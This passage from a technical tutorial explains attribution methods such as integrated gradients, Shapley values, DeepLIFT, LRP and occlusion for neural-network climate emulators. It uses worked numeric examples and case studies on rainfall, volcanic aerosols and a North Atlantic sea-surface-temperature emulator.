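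Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) be the output at the point x′ + t(x − x′). By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ at that point. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores, which therefore equals g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

The derivation works for any smooth path, so completeness alone does not justify choosing the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs the same score. Two inputs are interchangeable here if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same actual value and the same baseline value.

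### The recipe and the completeness check

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

Aᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

1. Choose the baseline x′ and compute f(x) and f(x′).
2. For each k from 1 to m, construct the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) and compute the gradient there.
3. Average the m gradients and multiply each entry by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
4. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).
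5. If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

For the example with a zero baseline, the correct total is 3.

| Steps | Score of a | Score of b | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1 | 4.00 | 33% |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1 | 3.10 | 3% |
| 50 | 2.04 | 1 | 3.04 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1 | 3.01 | 0.3% |

Using a single step gives input times gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. An emulator's rollout may also need more steps than a single prediction because it applies the network repeatedly.

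The percentage error becomes useless when f(x) and f(x′) are almost equal, because large positive and negative scores can then add up to nearly zero. Dividing the error by the sum of the scores' absolute values works better in that case. The check will also fail, however many steps the researcher uses, if the total score leaves out any input that differs from the baseline.

Passing the check shows that the total is right. Errors in individual cells can still cancel, so a researcher who wants to interpret fine detail should also double the number of steps and see whether the map changes. Completeness also does not show that the total is divided sensibly among the inputs, since a method that assigned the entire difference to one randomly chosen cell would pass too.

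When one baseline seems arbitrary, a researcher can compute integrated gradients from several baselines and average the maps, a variant known as expected gradients. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the values in the averaged map should sum to f(x) minus the mean output over the baselines.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a group among its members. Applied to an emulator, they need a baseline and an order for the inputs. Starting from the baseline, one switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. The Shapley value of an input is the average change it causes over all possible orders:

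Aᵢ(x) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here S runs over all groups of inputs that exclude i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. The value v(S) is the emulator's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this version baseline Shapley, to distinguish it from versions that represent missing inputs in other ways.

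In the two-temperature example, switching a raises the output by 2 and switching b raises it by 1 in both possible orders. The Shapley values are therefore (2, 1), the same as those from integrated gradients.

The two methods give the same scores when the function is a sum of separate effects, one for each input. They also agree when it is a sum of products in which each input appears at most once, and *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that they agree for sums of these two kinds of function. If an output depends on wind speed times humidity, for instance, both methods give each input half the credit when measured from zero.

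If the output is wind speed squared times humidity, integrated gradients gives two thirds of the credit to wind speed and one third to humidity, because wind speed contributes twice as much as humidity to the derivative along the path. Shapley values still give half to each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have switched from zero to their actual values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ more when a function has a limiting factor. Evaporation from land, for example, depends roughly on whichever is scarcer, water or energy. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, the limiting input, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, describe the preference for one answer over the other as somewhat subjective.

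Uniqueness theorems do not resolve the disagreement, because they apply to different sets of methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, proves that Shapley values are the only solution with a certain set of desirable properties. Integrated gradients is also unique, but only among methods that follow a single path. Shapley values average over many paths, each of which changes one input at a time.

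Changing one input at a time also creates unrealistic inputs. Partway through the changes, some cells of a temperature map have their actual values while their neighbours have baseline values, a patchwork unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients changes all the cells together in small steps, although a blend of two real states may still never occur in reality.

### DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap

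DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, aims for a similar result to integrated gradients in a single backward pass. The emulator first runs on the baseline and on the actual input, and the software stores the value of every unit in both runs. On the backward pass, wherever the chain rule would use the slope of a ReLU, DeepLIFT uses the ratio of the two differences:

multiplier = (change in the ReLU's output) / (change in the ReLU's input).

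This is the Rescale rule. The scores come from multiplying these ratios and the weights back through the network, then multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the example with a zero baseline, the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The multiplier is 2/3, so the score for a is 3 × 2/3 = 2, and the score for b is 1.

The Rescale multiplier is the average slope of the ReLU between the two values, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree for a single layer. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT as integrated gradients applied layer by layer. Across several layers, the results can differ because the average of a product of slopes need not equal the product of their averages. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT still usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially in simple networks.

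One consequence is that DeepLIFT scores can depend on how a network carries out a calculation, even if the result is always the same. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that can be written as

max(0, max(0, a) − 1 − max(0, b)) and max(0, max(0, a − 1) − max(0, b)).

The two networks return the same output for every a and b. At a = 3 and b = 1, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Both DeepLIFT results satisfy completeness, but the difference between them does not reflect the relationship the networks learned. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses the term "implementation invariance" for the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical attributions.

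DeepLIFT can lose completeness if a network multiplies its units together. Suppose the emulator computed max(0, a − 1) × max(0, b) instead of a sum. At (3, 2) the output would be 4. Integrated gradients from zero would assign 8/3 to a and 4/3 to b, which add up to 4. DeepLIFT, in the form Ancona and colleagues use, would assign 4 to each, for a total of 8. They observed this kind of failure in recurrent networks, whose gates multiply signals. Attention layers, common in recent weather models, do too, so the completeness check is as useful for DeepLIFT as for integrated gradients.

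Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately. They designed it for functions like min(x₁, x₂), where the Rescale rule assigns all the importance to the smaller input.

DeepLiftShap, also known as Deep SHAP, approximates Shapley values by computing DeepLIFT scores against each baseline in a set and averaging them. With the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2), the scores in the example are (2, 1) and (1, 0), which average to (1.5, 0.5). The averaged scores sum to 2, which equals the prediction of 3 minus the mean baseline output of 1. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares this extension of DeepLIFT to the way expected gradients extends integrated gradients.

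DeepLiftShap averages DeepLIFT results over multiple baselines, so the two methods are identical when there is only one. Xu and colleagues used zero baselines for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap on the North Atlantic emulator, and found the three maps almost identical. The match between DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap was guaranteed, so it does not confirm either map. The match with integrated gradients is a little more informative, because it suggests that DeepLIFT's shortcut caused little error for that prediction. But both methods measure the same change from the same baseline, so any distortion from the zero baseline would appear in both maps.

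### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, the share of the prediction that a unit receives on the way back is its relevance, and the relevance that reaches the inputs forms the map. Let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of unit i to the weighted sum of unit j in the next layer, and let zⱼ be the whole sum, including the bias. The epsilon rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ.

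The small number ε prevents division by almost zero. In the example, the relevance starts at 3. The final sum adds 2 from the ReLU and 1 from b, so if ε is negligible, the ReLU receives a relevance of 2 and b receives 1. The weighted sum inside the ReLU is also 2, with 3 from a and −1 from the bias. Input a therefore receives 3/2 of the ReLU's relevance, which is 3, and the bias receives −1. The input scores are (3, 1).

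In this example, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as input times gradient. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree, apart from the small effect of ε, if the network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs. The epsilon rule therefore has the same hidden baseline of zero, and its scores add up to the prediction only if the total includes the relevance assigned to the biases. Some versions of LRP leave the bias out of the denominator, which would give a score of 2 for a in this example. Researchers who use LRP should report which version they applied.

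A larger ε shrinks the scores. Higgs and colleagues used ε = 0.1 in their emulator of the Lorenz-63 system, and the same value would reduce the scores in the example to about (2.76, 0.97). Even so, their epsilon-rule scores had a correlation of 0.95 with input times gradient, so publishing both maps for a ReLU emulator adds very little.

With some other activation functions, the epsilon rule can fail badly. The rule effectively replaces a unit's slope with its output divided by its input. For softplus, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, an input of 0.01 produces an output of about 0.70, so the ratio is about 70, while the true slope is about 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores for such networks were concentrated on a few inputs and were not meaningful.

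The alpha-1-beta-0 rule shares relevance only among positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺] × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ⁺ is zᵢⱼ if that is positive and zero otherwise. At (3, 2) it gives (2, 1), which looks like a success. Keeping a at 3 and making b colder reveals the problem.

| b | Prediction | Integrated gradients from zero | Alpha-1-beta-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| −2 | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
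| −4 | 0 | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| −6 | −1 | (2, −3) | (−1, 0) |

When b is −2, its cooling effect disappears and the score for a is too low. When b is −4, two strong effects cancel and the map is blank. When b is −6, the rule gives a negative score to the warm place and none to the cold place that made the prediction negative.

No share in the formula is negative, so every input's score either has the same sign as the prediction or is zero. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, saw this effect in a network that predicted an artificial climate variable from sea surface temperature. In one case, the rule gave positive scores to the whole Atlantic, although most of it had lowered the true value. A linear model did not mix up positive and negative contributions, which suggests that the mixing grows with a network's complexity.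 Mixing can happen when an input raises the prediction through one hidden unit and lowers it more strongly through another, because the rule keeps the first effect and drops the second.

The rule suits classifiers better. Users of a classifier usually want to know what evidence in an image supports the class the network chose, and they can map the evidence for a different class separately. The score of the chosen class is also typically positive. A climate anomaly can just as easily be negative, and it is often the small difference between large opposing effects, such as heating by the sun and cooling by the wind, so leaving out the effects on one side changes the explanation. Higgs and colleagues suggest that such rules may still help identify what actively drove an extreme event such as a heatwave. In their emulator, applying alpha-1-beta-0 in just one layer lowered the correlation with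 input times gradient to 0.68.

### Shattered gradients

In a deep network, the gradient can change abruptly between almost identical inputs. Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs gives the network a different linear formula, and so a different gradient. More layers create more combinations, and a small change in the input is more likely to switch the network from one to another. The gradient then resembles random noise, even where the prediction changes smoothly. Researchers call this problem shattered gradients. On an importance map it appears as speckle, with strong positive and negative scores side by side.

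Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a convolutional network to count atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather maps. Saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients and an LRP rule equivalent to input times gradient all produced maps too noisy to interpret. The same methods had produced much cleaner maps for a network about half as deep that compared the areas of simple shapes. Depth may not be the whole explanation, because poor training could also make a network's gradient erratic. The atmospheric-river network had only 2,370 training samples and classified 62% of its test cases correctly, while the shape network had 450,000 samples and an accuracy above 99%.

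The simplest remedy, called SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradients. In the worked example at a = 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C raises a above its threshold 31% of the time, so its averaged score is 0.31 instead of 0. The average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the emulator, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains. Averaging absolute values instead loses this property and can make pure noise look important. The atmospheric-river maps remained too noisy to read even with SmoothGrad.

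The alpha-1-beta-0 rule gave smooth maps for the same network but lost the signs. Mamalakis and colleagues got clearer results by applying it only in the convolutional layers and using an ordinary LRP rule in the dense layers. The North Atlantic emulator has only convolutional layers, so combining the rules this way would be the same as using alpha-1-beta-0 throughout.

### What the methods cost

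The table shows each method's scores for the example at (3, 2), with a zero baseline for methods that use one. The amounts of computation listed are for one output number on one date.

| Method | Scores | Baseline | Completeness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (1, 0.5) | None | No | One backward pass |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0.5) | None | No | One backward pass |
| Input times gradient | (3, 1) | Hidden, zero | Only in special cases, such as linear models | One backward pass |
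| Integrated gradients | (2, 1) | Chosen | Yes, with enough steps | Usually 20–300 backward passes |
| DeepLIFT | (2, 1) | Chosen | Yes, unless units multiply each other | One backward pass and an extra forward pass |
| DeepLiftShap | (2, 1) | Chosen set | As for DeepLIFT, against the mean baseline output | One DeepLIFT calculation per baseline |
| LRP, epsilon | (3, 1) | Hidden, zero | Only if the biases' share counts | One backward pass |
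| LRP, alpha-1-beta-0 | (2, 1) | Hidden, zero | Total equals the prediction, but signs can be wrong | One backward pass |
| Exact Shapley values | (2, 1) | Chosen | Yes | 2ⁿ evaluations for n inputs |

Explaining one output cell of the North Atlantic emulator for all 1,280 training samples takes 1,280 backward passes with saliency and 64,000 with 50-step integrated gradients, both of which are feasible. Exact Shapley values are impossible to compute because, with 315,000 inputs, the number of evaluations has almost 95,000 digits. The usual shortcut is to sample a few random orders of the inputs, but even one order takes 315,000 evaluations for a single date.

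Shapley values are practical when there are few inputs. Higgs and colleagues computed them exactly for the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, which takes eight evaluations per state. For a larger emulator, a researcher can treat whole regions as single inputs. Ten ocean regions require 1,024 evaluations and give one score per region instead of a detailed map.

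## Computing importance by removing inputs

A researcher can also measure importance without gradients, by replacing part of the input and running the emulator again. This method is called occlusion. For one output on one date, it has five steps:

1. Run the emulator on the actual input x and record f(x).
2. Choose a group of inputs S, such as a patch of ocean, a whole variable or one past month.
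3. Replace the values in S, for example with their long-term averages, and leave all other inputs as they are.
4. Run the emulator again and record the new output.
5. Restore the original values and move on to the next group.

The score for the group is

O_S(x) = f(x) − f(x with S replaced).

A positive score means that the actual values in S raised the prediction, compared with the replacement values. For the function max(0, a − 1) + 0.5b at (3, 2), replacing each input in turn with zero gives scores of (2, 1), the same as integrated gradients.

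Occlusion works even if the emulator's code cannot compute derivatives. It also measures the effect of a large change, so at a = 0.5 it can detect the threshold that saliency misses if the replacement value is above 1 °C.

The number of runs depends on the number of input groups and not on the number of outputs, because each run produces a complete output map. For the North Atlantic emulator, patches of seven by seven cells would divide one input map into 180 patches. Removing each patch from each of the 36 input months would take 6,480 runs per date and give scores for all 8,750 output cells. Saliency takes 8,750 backward passes to cover the same outputs, but it scores every input value separately.

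### Patch size and replacement value

Researchers often slide a patch across the map one cell at a time and plot each score at the patch's centre. This blurs the result. If the prediction depends on a single cell, a seven-by-seven patch produces a block of 49 equal scores centred on that cell.

A smaller patch gives a sharper map but may miss important regions, because neighbouring cells carry nearly the same information and the emulator can still use the cells around the patch. A larger patch removes more of this shared information, but it may cover two areas with opposite effects, which then cancel. A patch with a fixed number of cells covers about half as much area at 60° latitude as at the equator, so a lower score there may be partly due to its smaller area.

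The replacement value plays the same role as the baseline in an attribution, so choosing zero or a long-term mean has the same consequences here. Researchers can also copy in the values from a different date. The patch then contains a pattern that really occurred, but the score depends on which date the researcher picked. Repeating the calculation with many dates and averaging the scores reduces this dependence but requires many more runs.

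### Removing one group or several

Removing inputs one at a time can give badly wrong estimates of their importance if they are redundant or interact. The inputs are redundant in the two-input network that illustrated saturation, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and they interact in the product x₁x₂, which is zero if either input is zero. The table shows each function's output when both inputs start at 1 and removed inputs are set to zero.

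| Inputs removed | Redundant inputs: 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) | Interacting inputs: x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion gives each of the redundant inputs a score of zero, although removing both together eliminates the whole output. It gives each input in the product a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input 1/2 in both cases.

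Occlusion scores therefore do not always satisfy completeness. Comparing the sum of the separate scores with the score for removing the inputs together shows whether this matters for a particular prediction. If removing them together has a much larger effect than the sum, the inputs are probably redundant.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. The 6,480 patches and months in the North Atlantic example form about 21 million pairs. It is more practical to remove inputs together when they are likely to carry the same information, such as the same patch of ocean in several consecutive months.

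### Change in output and change in error

Occlusion measures how much a prediction changes. Zeroed feature importance measures how much worse the predictions become when the researcher sets an input to zero:

importance = error with the input replaced − error with the actual input.

An input's importance can be measured by how much replacing it changes the prediction or how much it changes the error. The error is usually calculated over many predictions and requires the correct values. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose an emulator predicts an anomaly of 1.0 °C and the correct value is 0.6 °C. With one input replaced, it predicts 0.2 °C. The prediction changes by 0.8 °C, but the error is 0.4 °C in both cases, so the input's importance measured by error is zero. Importance measured by error can also be negative, which means that the predictions are better without the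 input. This score doesn't show whether the input warms or cools the prediction.

Permutation importance uses the same formula but shuffles an input's values among dates instead of setting them to zero, so each date gets a real value from another date. For seasonal data, shuffling within each calendar month is better because it prevents a January date from receiving a July temperature.

A third procedure is to train a new emulator without the input. This shows whether the other inputs can make up for its absence, but the new emulator may work differently from the original. Researchers use "ablation" both for retraining and for removing inputs from a trained network, so readers have to check which procedure a study used. Xu and colleagues used an ablation to check their importance maps of the North Atlantic emulator.

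### Masking patches of rainfall

Ham, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropogenic fingerprints in daily precipitation revealed by deep learning*, used occlusion to find where daily rainfall carries a signal of global warming. Their convolutional network takes a global map of one day's precipitation anomalies and estimates that year's global mean temperature. They trained it on 80 simulations from one climate model, covering 1850 to 2100, then applied it to satellite records and to reanalyses, which combine observations with a weather model. For 1980 to 2020, the yearly averages of its estimates correlated at 0.88 with observed temperatures in both datasets that cover the whole period.

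Before masking any regions, Ham and colleagues separated the rainfall anomalies by timescale and gave the network one component at a time. Variations lasting less than ten days produced most of the upward trend in estimated temperature. When the network was given only the long-term trend in rainfall, its estimates fell over time in three of the four datasets.

They then set the anomalies to zero in a patch of seven by seven cells, or 17.5 degrees on each side. They centred the patch on each grid cell in turn and repeated this for every day from 1980 to 2020, which took roughly 120 million runs per dataset. Finally, they calculated the linear trend of each cell's score over the 41 years.

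The resulting map shows which regions contributed to the rise in estimated temperature. A region with a large but constant effect would appear blank. The strongest positive trends were in the tropical eastern Pacific north of the equator, northern South America, the North Pacific, the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean.

Within these regions, the scores were highest on days when rainfall was far above or far below normal, and lowest when it was near normal. The low scores are partly due to the method, because replacing an anomaly near zero with zero changes very little. The high scores at both extremes are more informative, since a linear model would give the two extremes opposite signs. Ham and colleagues concluded that the network treats larger day-to-day swings in rainfall as a sign of warming. Rain gauges in the eastern United States, which is partly in the North Atlantic region, also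 show that these swings have grown.

The journal published the referees' comments in a *Peer Review File*. One referee questioned the use of seven-by-seven patches with a network whose convolution window is three by three, and asked for a comparison with other methods. Ham and colleagues replied that the two sizes need not match. This is reasonable, because the network's later layers combine information from the whole map. They also made three more maps:

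- one with patches of five by five cells
- one with a version of SHAP that used 1,000 random training samples as baselines
- one with integrated gradients, using a zero baseline and six points along the path.

All three maps showed largely the same regions as the original. The SHAP and integrated-gradients maps were less smooth because, according to Ham and colleagues, these methods score single cells. The SHAP map's agreement with the original supports the result most strongly, because the other two maps used zero as their reference, as the original did.

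Another referee asked whether it was valid to interpret regions and timescales in isolation when the network is highly nonlinear. In response, Ham and colleagues added the map for variations shorter than ten days to the map for those longer than a month. The sum closely resembled the map for unfiltered rainfall, so interactions between timescales were probably small. This check does not rule out interactions between regions. Testing for those would require masking several patches at once.

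They also repeated the occlusion with rainfall from climate models instead of observations. The map from 15 simulations by the model used in training had a correlation of 0.78 with the observational map, and the map from 20 different climate models had a correlation of 0.89.

### Zeroing variables after a volcanic eruption

*Using feature importance as an exploratory data analysis tool* (Ries, Goode and colleagues, 2025) applied zeroed feature importance to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. The eruption's aerosols warmed the stratosphere by absorbing radiation and cooled the surface by reflecting sunlight. These effects are well known, so the eruption is a useful test of whether the method finds them.

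The study used echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with random, fixed internal connections. Only the output weights need training, so fitting them takes little computation. One network predicted the next month's temperature in the stratosphere, and another predicted it near the surface. Their inputs were the amount of aerosol, a measure of radiation and past temperatures.

To score a variable in a given month, Ries and colleagues set it to zero everywhere for that month and the three before it, then measured how much this increased the error in the next month's temperature map. Removing only one month would have left much of the same information in the neighbouring months, while removing more than four often changed the results very little.

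The data came from a simplified climate model, a full climate model called E3SM and a reanalysis. The E3SM data included five simulations with the eruption and five without. Ries and colleagues measured each E3SM variable relative to its average in the simulations without the eruption, so setting the aerosols to zero meant replacing them with their usual amount for that month. The reanalysis has no simulations without the eruption, so zero there meant the average for 1991 to 1998, which included the eruption's effects.

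In all three datasets, the importance of aerosols rose sharply after the eruption and then declined. Ries and colleagues also varied the E3SM experiment to see how the scores responded.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on importance |
|---|---|
| Simulations without the eruption | No peak associated with the eruption |
| Eruptions of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the original size | Larger eruptions gave higher aerosol peaks |
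| Random noise as an extra input | The noise scored close to zero |
| Two extra measures of sulphate aerosol | Scores for past temperature fell clearly, and those for radiation fell slightly |
| Networks trained without the original aerosol variable | Scores for the remaining variables mostly rose |

The results for the noise and for eruptions of different sizes suggest that the method responds to real signals. Adding and leaving out aerosol variables showed that a variable's score also depends on which other inputs are available. Radiation scored low for most of the E3SM experiment, although it is part of the physical chain from aerosols to temperature. Ries and colleagues think the aerosol variable already captured most of radiation's effect. A low score is therefore not evidence that a variable has no physical role. Ries and colleagues also warn that correlated inputs can bias the method.

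They also computed the scores over the same years they used to train the networks, so some of the measured importance could reflect overfitting. Removing an input that a network had used to memorise its training data would also increase the error.

### The problem of unrealistic inputs

The main objection to removing inputs is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. The emulator's output may then change for that reason, even if the removed information was unimportant.

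Suppose the air over one region is at 0 °C and contains 3 grams of water vapour per kilogram. If a researcher replaces the humidity with a long-term mean of 8 grams, the air near the surface will hold about twice as much vapour as it physically can at that temperature. An emulator might then predict heavy rain. The resulting large importance score would suggest that the actual humidity was very important, even though the impossible combination of temperature and humidity had caused the change in the prediction.

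Higgs and colleagues point out that changing one input on its own generally makes the state inconsistent, because of physical balances and strong correlations. They suggest perturbing "super-features", which are physically coherent groups such as closely linked variables or a connected weather system. In the humidity example, this would mean replacing temperature, humidity and wind together. The perturbed state is more realistic, but the test no longer shows which of the three variables mattered.

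A researcher can also replace the patch with realistic values, for example from a date when conditions around it were similar. This reduces the jumps at the edges, but the score then measures only what the patch adds to the information around it. If the surroundings almost determine what is inside the patch, any realistic replacement will be close to the original and the score will be near zero, even if the emulator relies heavily on the patch.

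Agreement with a gradient-based method does not remove the objection, because integrated gradients also evaluates the network on artificial inputs, such as the rainfall maps that Ham and colleagues scaled down to 20% or 40% of their actual anomalies. But these maps have no sharp edges, so the two methods are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way.

### Emulators trained with missing variables

Another solution is to train the emulator with some inputs missing. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) did this with ACE2S, a version of ACE2 with random variation. They aimed to improve its forecasts by making it less dependent on any single input. Earlier versions had used carbon dioxide as a proxy for time, and a later version without that input underestimated recent warming.

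M-ACE2S is an emulator trained with some of its inputs masked. At each training step, a number between 0 and 20 was drawn, and that many of the 43 input variables were masked at random. Each masked variable was set to its global mean everywhere, and an extra input channel marked it as missing. The emulator still had to predict every output, including the next state of the masked variables.

Yermakov and colleagues trained both models on data from 1979 to 2008 and tested them on 2015 to 2024. They tried a second change, global mean removal, which subtracts the global mean surface temperature from all the temperature fields and supplies it as a separate input. The table shows the errors in global near-surface air temperature during the test period. A negative trend error means the model warmed too slowly.

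| Model | Global mean removal | Trend error (K per decade) | Typical error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2S | Yes | −0.28 | 0.40 |
| M-ACE2S | Yes | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| ACE2S | No | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| M-ACE2S | No | −0.24 | 0.51 |

Masking reduced the trend error in both cases, but lowered the typical error only when combined with global mean removal. It also increased the test-period errors in total atmospheric water. Each row describes a single trained model, so chance may explain part of the differences. A coarser version, again with global mean removal, was trained five times per configuration. Masking changed its average trend error only from −0.23 to −0.20 K per decade, which is less than the variation between trainings. The typical error fell more clearly, from 0.26 to 0.17 K.

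Yermakov and colleagues designed the masks to improve forecasts, but training with them should also make variable removal a fairer test of importance. Replacing surface temperature with its global mean gives the poles and the tropics the same temperature. ACE2S's training data included nothing like this, so its output could be almost arbitrary. M-ACE2S had at least one variable missing in about 95% of its training steps and learned to predict from the rest.

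To benefit from this, a researcher would have to mark the variable as missing in the extra channel and remove no more than 20 variables at once. The advantage is clearest for a single six-hour step. When Yermakov and colleagues trained the model on sequences of several steps, they masked variables only in the last step, so a long rollout with a variable missing throughout would still be unlike the training examples. The importance scores would apply to M-ACE2S and not to ACE2S, because the masks were meant to change how much the model depends on each input.

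Yermakov and colleagues always masked whole variables when training M-ACE2S, so the training does not prepare the model for missing patches. They warn that masking parts of a map would cause spectral ringing in this architecture. The network processes each field as a sum of smooth waves that cover the whole globe, and such a sum cannot reproduce the sharp edge of a patch without adding ripples elsewhere. Occlusion with sharp-edged patches would probably cause the same ripples, which could change predictions far from the patch, and those changes could look like teleconnections on the importance map.

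## A full study: an emulator of North Atlantic surface temperature

Xu and colleagues, from the US national laboratories at Brookhaven and Los Alamos, presented their study of the North Atlantic emulator at a 2021 workshop on modelling oceans and climate change. Their paper is short enough to follow from start to finish. They compare several standard methods, check the maps with an experiment, and draw two conclusions about teleconnections that are hard to reconcile.

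### The data

Xu and colleagues trained the emulator on simulated ocean data from the last 800 years of a CESM2 control run. CESM2 is a physical model of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice with a grid spacing of about one degree. In a control run, greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay fixed, in this case at pre-industrial levels. The run therefore has no warming trend for a network to rely on, and all its variations arise within the simulated climate.

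*A Bayesian Deep Learning Approach to Near-Term Climate Prediction* (Luo, Nadiga and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, describes in more detail how the team prepared data from the same simulation. They replaced the monthly temperatures with a 12-month moving average to remove the seasonal cycle, which is easy to predict, and subtracted each cell's long-term mean. The temperatures ranged from −1.79 to 30.41 °C before preparation and from −1.68 to 1.35 °C after it. The 2021 paper mentions negative input values, so the team probably prepared the data the same way for that study. If so, the study's zero baseline represents each cell's long-term mean.

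The team trained the network on 1,280 samples, each with 36 smoothed input maps, and validated it on another 2,048. The samples cannot all be independent, because the training inputs contain 46,080 maps and 800 years have only 9,600 months, so many samples must share months.

### The network

The emulator is a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer within a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. Its first half shrinks the maps from 70 by 125 cells to 35 by 63 and then to 18 by 32. The second half enlarges them again and returns a single map. The parameter counts in the paper's appendix add up to 606,300, compared with 450 million for ACE2.

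Training minimised the mean squared error. The network returns a number for every cell on the rectangular map, including land cells, where sea surface temperature has no meaning. A mask then removes the land values from the prediction.

### Why the team kept DeepLIFT

After preliminary trials, Xu and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with three methods that use a baseline: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap. They ran all four with Captum, a PyTorch library of explanation methods.

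The team compared the methods on a cell off the coast of Greenland and showed the scores for the oldest and newest input months. The three methods with baselines produced nearly identical maps that followed the coastline closely. Guided backpropagation highlighted a larger area, which the team attributed to shattered gradients. They used DeepLIFT for the rest of the study.

The sharp coastline is weaker evidence for DeepLIFT than it appears. Land cells in the input are commonly filled with zeros. If they were here, they match the baseline, and DeepLIFT must give them a score of zero whatever the network has learned. Guided backpropagation has no baseline, so its scores can spread over land.

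The zero baseline also lowers the scores of ocean cells whose temperatures are near their long-term means. Guided backpropagation may therefore have highlighted a larger area partly because its scores are closer to sensitivities than to attributions. This affects the study's main result, that importance is confined to a small neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood's size depends on the method and the team used one of the methods that gave a smaller area.

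### Maps for two ocean cells and a land cell

The team next chose one input at random and explained the one-month prediction at three places: an ocean cell with a positive value, an ocean cell with a negative value and a cell on land. To compare the 36 input months, they added up the absolute scores in each month's map:

C(m) = Σ |A(m, c)|, summed over all cells c,

where A(m, c) is the score of cell c in month m. Plotting C(m) against the month gives a monthly curve.

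For both ocean cells, the curve was highest at the most recent input month. The maps for that month highlighted only the area around the chosen cell.

The land cell also received a map, although the mask discards its prediction. DeepLIFT explains the value that the network computes before the mask is applied, and this value was not zero, especially near the shore. The highlighted area showed which inputs had produced it. The monthly curve was not clearly higher for recent months, and it peaked 31 months back.

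The land cell is useful as an accidental control. DeepLIFT produces a map even for an output that nobody uses, so a neat highlighted patch does not show that the network has learned anything about the climate there. But the land cell's curve differed from those of the ocean cells, so the method does not automatically give the latest month the highest score. The peak in the ocean curves therefore probably reflects something the network learned.

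Summing absolute values stops small positive and negative scores from cancelling, so for both kinds of cell, thousands of faint scores scattered across a map can add up to a noticeable total. A high C(m) may come from one strong region or from widespread noise, and only that month's map can show which.

### Averages over the training set

A single date might be unusual, so Xu and colleagues computed maps for all the training samples. They averaged the positive and negative scores separately, because a region that raises the prediction in some years and lowers it in others would otherwise seem unimportant. They then calculated monthly curves from the positive averages, the negative averages and the two combined.

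They showed the averaged maps for one ocean cell in the upper middle of the region, which particularly interested the climate scientist advising them. For one-month predictions, the map for the most recent month again highlighted only the area around the cell. They report three findings from this part of the study.

**Dependence on a small neighbourhood.** The averaged map agreed with the maps for single predictions. The team did not give the neighbourhood's width in cells or kilometres, so other researchers cannot easily check whether they get the same result.

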